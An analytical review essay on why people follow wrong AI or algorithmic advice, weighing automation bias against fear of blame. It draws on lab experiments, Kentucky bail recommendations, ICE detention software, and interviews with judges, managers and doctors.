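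Part of the reason may be that an analyst can take some of the blame. In explaining their feelings, some participants who had gone to the analyst against office custom blamed the analyst. Kornowicz and colleagues report that people blame technology less than they blame humans, and that this increased regret over choosing AI. But the experiment tested a choice between two advisers. A consultant who had asked the AI, rejected a good suggestion and then lost the client might have felt even worse.

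Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, also found that AI was a poor shield from blame. In their first study, 302 people imagined being on a two-member team that had discriminated against bank loan applicants. The story didn't show which member was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at 48 if their partner was an AI and 41 if it was a human. In three further studies, the difference was between 9 and 14 points, and it appeared whether people were judging themselves or someone else. The researchers think people see AI as having less freedom to act, and so see the human as the one who could have done something.

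The stories about loans did not specify whether the human had followed or overruled the AI, so they cannot show which draws more blame. They do suggest that "the AI told me to" is a weaker excuse than "my colleague told me to". That fits the cases of missed scans, where agreeing with the AI gave little clear protection from blame unless people knew how accurate it was. It also makes defensive deference more likely to come from the penalty for overriding the AI than from the cover gained by following it.

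### From stories to real courts and employers

Tacconelli and colleagues point out that real courts have decided too few negligence cases involving medical AI to check these results. Participants in the experiments read a short story and answered alone, whereas jurors hear experts from both sides, one of whom would probably explain how often the software is wrong. Most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury, although a lawyer's guess about the verdict affects the size of the settlement. The German physicians worked in university hospitals and may have had less experience with malpractice cases than court-appointed experts.

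The medical stories also all begin after a patient has been harmed, but a doctor has to decide before knowing the outcome. The doctor's risk of liability depends on how likely harm is as well as on how a jury would react to it. Tobia and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI's standard advice will hurt the patient. Following the advice would make the doctor easier to defend in court, but overriding it might prevent both the injury and the lawsuit. Following the AI therefore offers less protection as a doctor's private doubts grow, which limits how far defensive deference should go, at least when the doctor's main fear is a lawsuit over harm to the patient.

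The stories may also leave out some of the pressure to follow AI. They start with a lawsuit already under way, so they cannot show whether ignoring a warning makes a patient more likely to sue or a hospital more eager to settle. They also omit the reactions of colleagues, insurers and licensing boards. A manager in a real company, however, sees an employee make many decisions over several years, and may come to trust that employee's overrides more than a stranger handing out a single bonus would.

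Whether people defer defensively depends on the blame they expect, which may differ greatly from the blame they would get. About a third of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable if they overrode their software, though few of them have probably seen a jury decide such a case. Radiologists who overestimate the danger may defer even when a jury would have sided with them. If a doctor has never thought about lawsuits, a real penalty won't change what that doctor does until someone gets sued.

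## Do higher stakes and accountability reduce overreliance or increase it?

The two explanations predict opposite effects when people have more to lose. If people follow wrong advice because they aren't checking it, higher stakes should make them check more and follow it less. If they follow it because they fear blame for overriding it, holding them more accountable for outcomes should make them follow it more. In most laboratory experiments, paying people for accuracy or holding them accountable for their decisions reduces overreliance, but much of it remains.

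The effect depends on whether the pressure raises the stakes of the decision itself or only the penalty for going against the advice. In the earlier bail example, an extra penalty of 4 for a bad release against the advice lowered the judge's threshold for detention from 0.20 to 0.11. Suppose an unnecessary detention and a bad release become ten times as harmful, at 10 and 40, but the extra penalty stays at 4. The threshold rises to 10/54, or about 0.19, so the judge acts almost as if there were no penalty. If only the penalty grows tenfold, the threshold falls to 1/45, or about 0.02, and the judge hardly ever overrides a recommendation to detain.

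Paying people to be right can reduce defensive deference as well as automation bias. A drop in overreliance is therefore evidence of automation bias only if people had no blame to fear. An increase is a better sign of defensive deference, but it isn't proof, because someone who thinks the machine has better judgement may rely on it more when a decision is important.

### Accountability in simulated cockpits

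Many people follow wrong advice even when nobody asks them to account for it. Skitka reports that in the simulated flights described earlier, 23% of the students with an automated aid followed all six of its wrong instructions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people in a simulated cockpit were less prone to automation bias if they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

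But the researchers could not assign anyone a feeling of accountability. A careful person may both feel accountable and check the gauges, and someone who has just spent a flight checking gauges may be more likely to report having felt accountable. Imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because they already expect to answer for their flying. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. That suggests some of them really believed the automation, although the false memories could have formed afterwards.

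Imposed accountability reduced automation bias in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. In Skitka's other experiments, training reduced only commission errors. Accountability may have helped with omissions because it gave people a reason to keep watching the gauges when the aid was silent.

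Accountability also helped in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students identified friends and enemies in a combat simulation. The automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were held accountable. Each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students, so this result needs repeating.

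People can also be held accountable without reporting that they feel more accountable. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game involved no wrong advice, and people who think nobody is collecting data may not try very hard.

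### Accountability for process and for outcomes

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes process accountability, which means having to justify how one reached a decision, from outcome accountability, which means having to answer for how it turned out. Under pure process accountability, a manager judges employees on their efforts, with little regard for the results.

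In the most influential review of this research, published in 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found, as Wilkins reports, that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know what their audience thought. People who learn of it afterwards can only defend the choice they have made. People who know what the audience wants to hear can save effort by saying it, while those who don't know have to prepare for objections from any side. Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that people think more self-critically when the audience cares about how they decide than when it cares only about a particular result.

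This could explain why accountability helps in simulated cockpits but may do harm elsewhere. A student in the simulated flights who expected questions could best prepare by reading the gauges, and had no excuse for copying the aid. But a radiologist whose hospital reviews only missed diseases may expect the reviewers to ask why anyone would dismiss a correct warning, and can avoid that question by following up every mark. If the hospital instead reviewed a random sample of cases and asked how the radiologist reached each decision, following a mark without studying the image would be harder to defend.

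The audience's opinion of AI matters too. The managers in the previous section who paid smaller bonuses to workers who overrode AI gave them a reason to follow it even if they had checked its advice carefully. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who must report to a third party may make worse decisions because they anticipate what that party wants. For instance, a manager may rely on an algorithm's estimate because they expect the report's readers to value it.

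Process accountability is not always better. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people accountable for outcomes made more accurate forecasts than people accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters answer many questions and find out how they did, so they can learn from their results. They also don't usually have a machine's recommendation on record that could show they were wrong to disagree with it. Process accountability can also encourage deference if the approved process is to follow the AI, because employees who have to show that they followed the procedure have one more reason not to override the AI.

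Neither kind of accountability will produce useful checking if people are unable to check. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, argue that people can be responsible for decisions made with an algorithm only if they have the skills and knowledge to understand and question it. They also note that employers often expect staff to decide faster once such a system is in place, while still holding them responsible for the results. Greater accountability could make staff more anxious about their mistakes without helping them find those mistakes.

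### Paying people for accuracy when the AI is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether people would follow wrong AI advice when they could say "I don't know" instead. The researchers asked online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and let some participants see its answers.

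In the first experiment, the 314 participants were not paid for accuracy. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% among those who could consult it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using wrong answers saved in advance. This time, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% among those who could consult it.

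The other three experiments, with 812, 843 and 853 people, added financial incentives. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Participants saw the payment rules once, at the start, in the first of these experiments, and with every question in the other two. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

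| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Said "I don't know": without AI | Said "I don't know": with AI | Correct: without AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payments explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payments repeated | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, payments repeated | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
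| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people rely on the AI somewhat less. When they had to request its advice, money reduced the number of questions for which they did so, on average, from 5.44 to 4.93 in the first of these experiments and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the second. In the two experiments that repeated the payments, money narrowed the gap in correct answers between people with and without AI by about a third. It did not make people without AI more accurate in those two experiments, so the gain probably came from resisting the AI's answers rather than from more effort in general.

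Most of the harm remained, though. Based on the figures from the last experiment, a paid participant who saw the AI's answers would lose about 39 cents on average over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for one without AI. A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would lose nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to such tools had good reason to expect a right answer. Someone who remembers nothing about a film has no evidence against the AI's suggestion, so following it may be reasonable. The fall in correct answers is better evidence of overreliance. Without payment, people answered 27.5% of questions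 correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI, so many of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

The participants also seem to have believed the AI. In the experiment with 812 people, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. People without AI said "I don't know" more often, presumably with low confidence, which could explain some of the difference. But even if they reported zero confidence each time, their confidence in the remaining answers would average only about 36. When participants were paid for accuracy, average confidence with AI was still 73.5. Someone who doubted the AI but followed it for protection would have had no reason to report such high confidence, since the payments did not depend on reported confidence.

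Fear of blame is an unlikely cause of these errors. The participants were anonymous to each other, nobody was going to sue or dismiss them, and a wrong answer cost them 10 cents whether or not the AI had suggested it. Some may have thought the researchers wanted them to use the AI, or may have dreaded ignoring an answer that turned out to be right. But the simplest explanation for most of the remaining errors is that the AI changed what people believed. These experiments are therefore good evidence that automation bias can cause a lot of overreliance without defensive deference. Because the participants had almost no fear of blame, the experiments can't show how much it would have added.

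Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar results from experiments published in 2026, in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI gave right or wrong answers. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate this pattern.

People may also choose not to check because it isn't worth the effort to them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a model in which workers with no psychological bias decide how much to delegate and how carefully to check. A tiny difference in their ability to check can lead to a sharp difference in behaviour, and some workers check less than their employer would want. Ten cents may not have been enough to make careful thinking worthwhile for some of the people answering film questions. Larger payments would help show how much of their overreliance came from choosing not to make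 the effort.

### When people choose not to look

Higher stakes can also make people avoid information. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and helped decide whether a private American lender would approve real $10,000 loans. Chan recruited 2,512 people online and showed them pairs of unemployed borrowers (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). An AI rated one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

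Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. Many could also choose whether to see the AI's prediction and an explanation of it. The explanation might reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them. About 80% chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

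People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the AI's prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. They might have skipped it just because they intended to follow the AI anyway. To test this, Chan replaced race and gender in some versions with an irrelevant detail. According to the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), this detail was whether a phone number was odd or even. With this change, the difference between the two payment groups almost disappeared. People paid for repayment seem to have skipped the explanation to avoid finding out whether their profitable choice was discriminatory.

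Participants had reason to expect that learning how the predictions were made would be uncomfortable. When explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. But when Chan let participants reduce the bonuses of others who had accepted biased recommendations, they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to see the explanation. Avoiding the explanation therefore probably helped people's self-image more than their reputation.

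These participants could easily be mistaken for inattentive ones, like the judge in the earlier example who had no reason to open a defendant's file. But their motive was financial, rather than the fear of blame that drives defensive deference, and the recommendation was not wrong in the sense of losing the lender money. The experiment shows that a financial interest in the outcome can stop people looking for reasons to object, which could cause overreliance when the advice is wrong.

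People can undervalue explanations even without such a motive. In a second experiment, Chan asked people to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan and to say how much they would pay for an explanation of the AI's "high risk" label. The AI might have given that label because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they now had a good reason to doubt the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when Chan guided people through the reasoning. So people who want to be accurate can still fail to see that checking the AI's reasons would let them use what they know.

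### Work from an "AI employee"

Some companies now give AI systems names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes managers check AI-written work less carefully. Managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Some believed they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

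Among all 813 managers, the label had no significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. It did seem to affect managers whose own companies listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, who made up 23% of a larger initial survey. In this group, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work found about 30% of the errors, compared with 37% for those who thought they had used an AI tool. When dividing 100 points of accountability for the documents, the ALEX-3 reviewers also gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more.

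These results come from a small part of the sample, probably around 60 managers for each label. The evidence for the shift in accountability is weaker than the evidence for the drop in errors found. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the drop as 18% and attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning that it applied only to this group. A company that has not already put AI agents on its charts may not see the same effect from calling its software an employee.

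Both explanations can account for part of this. The managers may have checked less because they thought of the documents as somebody else's work, which would be a failure of attention. But in the group with AI agents on their charts, about 72% of those reviewing ALEX-3's work also asked for another reviewer, even though this could cost them money, compared with 50% of those who thought they had used a tool. That looks like an attempt to share responsibility, and Wiles leans towards this interpretation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, describing the managers' attitude as "it's already not my job".

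Asking for another reviewer was often sensible, though, because the experiment rewarded managers for doing so if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and on average they had found far fewer. Managers also reported no more confidence in signing off ALEX-3's documents than the tool's, so greater trust in the AI probably doesn't explain the missed errors. Fear of overriding it probably doesn't either, because correcting a mistake in a draft carried no penalty. The missed errors were probably closer to complacency, but how hard managers looked probably depended more on their sense of responsibility than on their trust. Some managers may have strategically left errors they noticed for the next reviewer, but the researchers recorded only the errors that managers flagged.

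## What do bail courts, clinics and public offices show?

Judges can lose elections over a bad release and doctors can lose lawsuits over a missed disease, so defensive deference should be easier to find in their work than in anonymous online experiments. But court and hospital records rarely show what judges and doctors privately believed. The most useful records come from Kentucky, where Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

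### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky judges usually decide bail over the phone. In the period Albright studied, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed each person booked into jail and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether to demand money for the defendant's release. Albright calls bail lenient when the judge demanded no money.

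The officer also calculated a risk score by adding up points from 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. The maximum score was 24, but officers told judges only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

In June 2011, a new state law intended to reduce the number of people in jail recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring formula. The lenient recommendation covered about 90% of cases, while judges had been granting lenient bail in about a third. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off for lenient bail at 4 points instead of 14.

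Albright derives two rival predictions. If a recommendation matters only because it gives judges information about the defendant, the law should have had no effect, because the recommendation followed mechanically from a risk level that judges could already hear. If it also gives judges some protection when a release turns out badly, lenient bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed as common as before for high-risk ones.

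Albright took the change in lenient bail after June 2011 among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and subtracted the change among high-risk defendants, a method called differences-in-differences. The subtraction helps to account for any other reason judges might have become more lenient that summer, since it would probably have affected high-risk defendants too. By this measure, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, an increase of about half. The analysis left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the law would have changed the mix of people arrested for them.

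The second method compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the first came with a recommendation for lenient bail. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Some of that gap had other causes. The officer described those below the cut-off as moderate risk and those above it as high risk, and those just above it were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so the recommendation increased the chance of lenient bail by about 40% for defendants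 near the cut-off.

### Had judges used the risk levels all along?

Another change in the law complicates this result. Before June 2011, judges could hear a defendant's risk level but did not have to consider it. The law then required them to consider it. Some judges may have started releasing moderate-risk defendants because they were hearing for the first time that the risk was only moderate.

To find out how often judges had used the risk levels before the law, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. Both groups got the same recommendation, so only the label could cause a difference between them that grew when the law took effect.

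| Cut-off | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the lower cut-off, the old gap was 80% of the new one. If the judges who ignored risk levels would have reacted to them as other judges did, then judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the label was new, so the 6.2 points include a fifth of its effect. The label's effect at the upper cut-off was at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, so it accounts for at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40%.

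This range treats the 80% as exact, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had actually used the risk levels in only half of cases, the label's effect could have been as large as 13 points, and half of that would be enough to explain the entire change at the upper cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who studied the same law, write that Kentucky's risk tools "were not consistently used" before 2011, which is compatible with 80% but also with a much lower figure.

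Albright's other check doesn't depend on this estimate. It covers people arrested for misdemeanours whose score was 0, meaning they had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge didn't need a label to see that these defendants were low risk. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, so the law did more than inform judges about defendants.

This check is weak evidence against the idea that judges wanted someone else to take the blame. A person with no record is unlikely to cause a scandal, so a judge has little need for someone else to blame. But judges had been requiring money bail from a third of these people. They may have feared even a rare disaster, or they may have had reasons unrelated to risk, such as habit.

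### Blame, obedience or a new default?

Albright interprets the results as a change in judges' liability. In *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright explains that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In another version of the paper's abstract, on the bank's website, Albright writes only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". This is closer to what the data can support, because that cost can change without anyone fearing blame.

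Setting money bail took extra effort. The law made lenient bail what Stevenson and Doleac call the "presumptive default", so a judge who wanted to require money had to give a reason. A couple of words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. But even a small effort can tip a borderline decision when a judge has only a few minutes to make it, so the default might have worked just as well on a judge whom nobody could punish.

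Some judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect rather than fear. Others may have been persuaded that the state was jailing too many people. They would then have accepted more risk without changing their estimates of how risky each defendant was. In the threshold model, all of these judges would look the same as one who wanted protection from blame.

The recommendation could also have changed judges' beliefs about risk. Judges could tell from the labels that a moderate-risk defendant was more likely to be rearrested than a low-risk one, but not how likely either was. A judge who had taken "moderate" to mean dangerous could reasonably infer from the recommendation that it did not. Albright's first prediction leaves this out because Albright assumes that a recommendation only repeats the risk level. New beliefs are a poor explanation for the rise among people with a score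 of 0, but they might explain some of the rise among people with a score of 13.

Even if Albright is right that judges became more lenient because they had cover, that would not show that they followed advice they doubted. One judge might have believed all along that a defendant should go home and demanded money bail only out of fear of the headlines. The recommendation would then have allowed this judge to act on their own judgement. Stevenson and Doleac describe this as a possible benefit of risk tools, which could give judges political cover to be lenient "when that is their preference". Another judge might have thought the defendant dangerous and released them anyway because the legislature would share the blame. Only the second decision is defensive deference, but both would count towards the 30 to 40%. Researchers cannot separate the two because nobody recorded the judges' private views.

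The law's protection also can't have been very strong, because judges kept rejecting the advice. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70% and others almost never did, although the same law protected all of them. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that judges' area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed recommendations, but left half of the variation unexplained. Differences this large suggest that a judge's own views matter a great deal.

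The effect on the number of people in jail was small as well. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but within a couple of years it had fallen below where it started. This share includes people who paid for their release, so many of those who benefited from the law probably would have got out anyway and only saved money. If the recommendation protected judges from blame, one might expect the gain to last as long as the law did. The decline is easier to explain if judges complied with the new policy for a while and then returned to their old habits, though they might also have found that following the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped. Without a comparison with high-risk defendants, we also can't rule out causes unrelated to the recommendation.

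Virginia tried something similar with sentencing in 2002, when it adopted a tool that identified the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders and recommended that judges give them an alternative to prison or jail, or a shorter stay. The median judge followed the recommendation for about 40% of them, and the overall share of eligible offenders who got such a sentence went from 34% to 33%. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge. If judges feared looking soft on crime, a recommendation to be lenient evidently did little to reassure them.

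None of this shows that following the advice was a mistake. Albright measures bail decisions, and nobody knows which of the additional releases a fully informed judge would have opposed. Sentencing guidelines, which long predate AI, provide a better example of wrong advice in court. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who examined mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence and found that recommendations that were too high or too low affected the actual sentence. A judge who noticed a miscalculation could have corrected it with little fear, because the corrected recommendation would have provided the same protection. The errors probably got through because judges didn't check, which suggests that complacency can cause overreliance even in a job where people have plenty to fear.

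### Judges before an election

In the election study mentioned earlier, Angelova and colleagues examined the opposite pressure, to keep people in jail. Their appendix describes 38,953 bail cases from November 2016 to July 2019, heard by 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. An algorithm recommended detention for 20% of the defendants. Judges usually disagreed with that advice, and 67% of these defendants got out before trial, compared with 88% of those the algorithm recommended for release.

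Just before a competitive election, judges on the ballot became more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain, but their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. The timing strongly suggests that they were thinking about voters, because the algorithm was no better in the months before the election than at other times. It is less clear that they were deferring to the algorithm.

Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches, to satisfy voters who favour them. A judge who became harsher for this reason and ignored the algorithm would still seem to follow its detention advice more often. The additional people detained would mostly be those the judge would previously have only narrowly released, and the algorithm would also rate many of them high risk.

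Looking at defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing helps a little to separate deference from harshness, because a more deferential judge should release more of them and a harsher judge fewer. But a judge could be both harsher and more deferential, and the two changes could cancel out. A better test would use the algorithm's cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. If judges were harsher in general, detention should increase about equally for defendants just below and just above the cut-off. If they were deferring to the recommendation, it should increase mainly for those just above, where the algorithm starts to recommend detention.

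Even if these judges were deferring, they may not have been relying on the algorithm too much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, so following it more often might have been an improvement. The election study found little change in pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests), though detaining more people should prevent some of it. If judges detained an extra 3 of every 100 defendants, and a third of those would have missed court or been rearrested, misconduct would fall by only one percentage point, which would be easy to miss with 17 judges up for election. The result gives no sign that voters' attention improved decisions, but it doesn't prove that the extra detentions prevented no misconduct.

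### Immigration officers and their supervisors

A software change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) produced a larger shift than Kentucky's law, but the cause of that shift is less clear. ICE officers decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. Until June 2017, a risk-assessment tool recommended detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and made referrals much rarer, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

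Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release people but almost none of the recommendations to detain them. Officers who feared being blamed for a release would behave this way, but so would officers who simply preferred detention. An officer who would detain nine people in ten without any software will agree with most advice to detain and disagree with most advice to release, even without deferring to the software.

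Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes ICE made to its flight-risk scores at the same time. ICE officers might have detained more people because the scores convinced them that more people would abscond. In Kentucky, the scoring formula stayed the same, so Albright could at least ask whether the recommendation had an effect beyond the prediction.

Unlike judges, the officers also had supervisors, who became more likely after the change to overrule releases ordered against the tool's advice. An officer who expected to be overruled had little reason to order such a release, even if the officer had no fear of what the person would do afterward. That is a strategic reason to follow doubtful advice, but acting on it is closer to obeying an instruction than to protecting oneself against a bad outcome. Hausman argues that ICE had in effect adopted a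 policy of detaining more people and carried it out through its software.

### What judges say about risk scores

In interviews, researchers can at least ask people what they believed. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts about how they used risk scores when deciding on pretrial release. According to Feiner (2024), in *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges and also spent 50 hours watching bond hearings.

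The judges did say they relied on the scores to get through less serious cases quickly, even when they weren't confident that the scores were legitimate. Hearings often last less than five minutes. Judges deferred most readily in minor cases, where they saw little danger to their reputations if they made a mistake, so their main motive there seems to have been saving time rather than avoiding blame.

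In cases of rape or domestic violence, fear pushed judges to override the tool. They were wary of low scores for these defendants, partly because they thought the tool misjudged such crimes. For instance, they believed that someone without a long criminal record could still be dangerous to a partner. But they also worried about themselves, and one judge described releasing a person who then hurts someone as "your worst nightmare". The protection from blame that a low score offered evidently did not outweigh that fear.

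Judges did use scores as cover when it suited them. If an alleged victim wanted someone locked up, a judge could explain that the score and the statute had determined the bond. Feiner reports that judges' use of a score often depended on whether it would help them justify a decision they already wanted to make. A judge who does this isn't deferring to the tool, because the judge would have made the same decision without it.

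These accounts are somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that Kentucky's judges became more lenient because they could put some of the blame on the law. One possible explanation is that a recommendation from the legislature protects judges from blame better than a checklist score does. Another is that most of the change in Kentucky came from minor cases, in which judges elsewhere also say they are happy to follow the tool. The judges interviewed may also have given a more dramatic account than their records would support, since frightening cases are easier to remember than routine ones.

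Some apparent overrides may not be decisions about the tool. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) found that organisational influences, including how information reached judges, helped to explain their resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending. If a score never reaches the judge, or arrives in a file that the judge has no time to open, the record could still show the judge rejecting the tool's advice, even though neither trust in the score nor fear of going against it could have affected the decision.

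### What managers mean by a defensive decision

The survey of German public managers by Artinger and colleagues has the best figures on how often people admit to protecting themselves at work. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions had a defensive component, but 17% said that at least half did. Managers also gave examples, which are more informative than the average because they show what the managers were protecting themselves from.

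In 35% of the 298 examples the researchers analysed, the manager wanted to avoid conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19%, the manager gave in to pressure from a superior. One manager avoided a confrontation by keeping a senior colleague whom they expected to damage the team. Some of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from above, despite thinking an external one would do the job better. Most managers, unlike most doctors, did not see legal consequences as an important reason for deciding defensively.

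The most common motive in the survey's examples, avoiding conflict, would seldom be a reason to defer to AI, because software doesn't take offence when someone rejects its advice. It could be a reason if a superior had chosen the system or expected everyone to use it, because rejecting its advice would then mean disagreeing with the superior. The managers' answers therefore suggest that defensive deference in offices would depend more on who supports the AI than on what it recommends.

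Some of the examples hardly involve self-protection. One manager said the team had stayed with a poor IT supplier when it should have made the effort to find another. Others blamed a shortage of staff or information. The average of 2.5 decisions therefore probably includes some made for reasons like these rather than out of fear.

It is also hard to say whether the average is too high or too low. The invitation was passed down through six levels of management, and each manager chose whether to forward it. Artinger and colleagues think managers who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it, which would make the average too low. They also expect people to admit to fewer defensive decisions than they make, even anonymously. But people with a grievance about how their office makes decisions may have been keener to take part, which would push the average up.

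People may also see fear more readily in others than in themselves. When managers explained why defensive decisions happen, 11% of their explanations concerned people being afraid, mostly colleagues. None of the examples they gave from their own experience was about someone being overly afraid. They also blamed politics more often when explaining defensive decisions in general than when describing particular ones. Yet managers whose work was directly influenced by local politicians did not report more defensive decisions. Artinger and colleagues suspect that politics was sometimes a scapegoat. If so, a survey about AI could have the same problem, because fear of legal trouble is an easy explanation for having followed a machine.

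### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Doctors talk much more about the law. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors at one American health system in 2022. The interviewers described imaginary AI tools, including one that flagged patients at risk of suicide, and asked about their benefits and risks.

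One family doctor imagined talking to a flagged patient, concluding that they were not about to harm themselves, and then learning that they had died by suicide. The doctor wondered whether the flag would create a legal liability. This is close to a pure case of the fear behind defensive deference. In a 2023 magazine article that Albright quotes, a school therapist had the same worry about letting someone go when "this thing" had rated them high risk.

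But others in the same interviews worried about following an AI. A psychiatrist said that if a colleague decided to "trust the machine" and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A doctor who believes this has no safe option and may as well do what seems best for the patient. Neither of these doctors said what they would do about a flag they doubted. The first might have sent the patient to hospital to be safe, or written a careful note explaining why the patient could go home.

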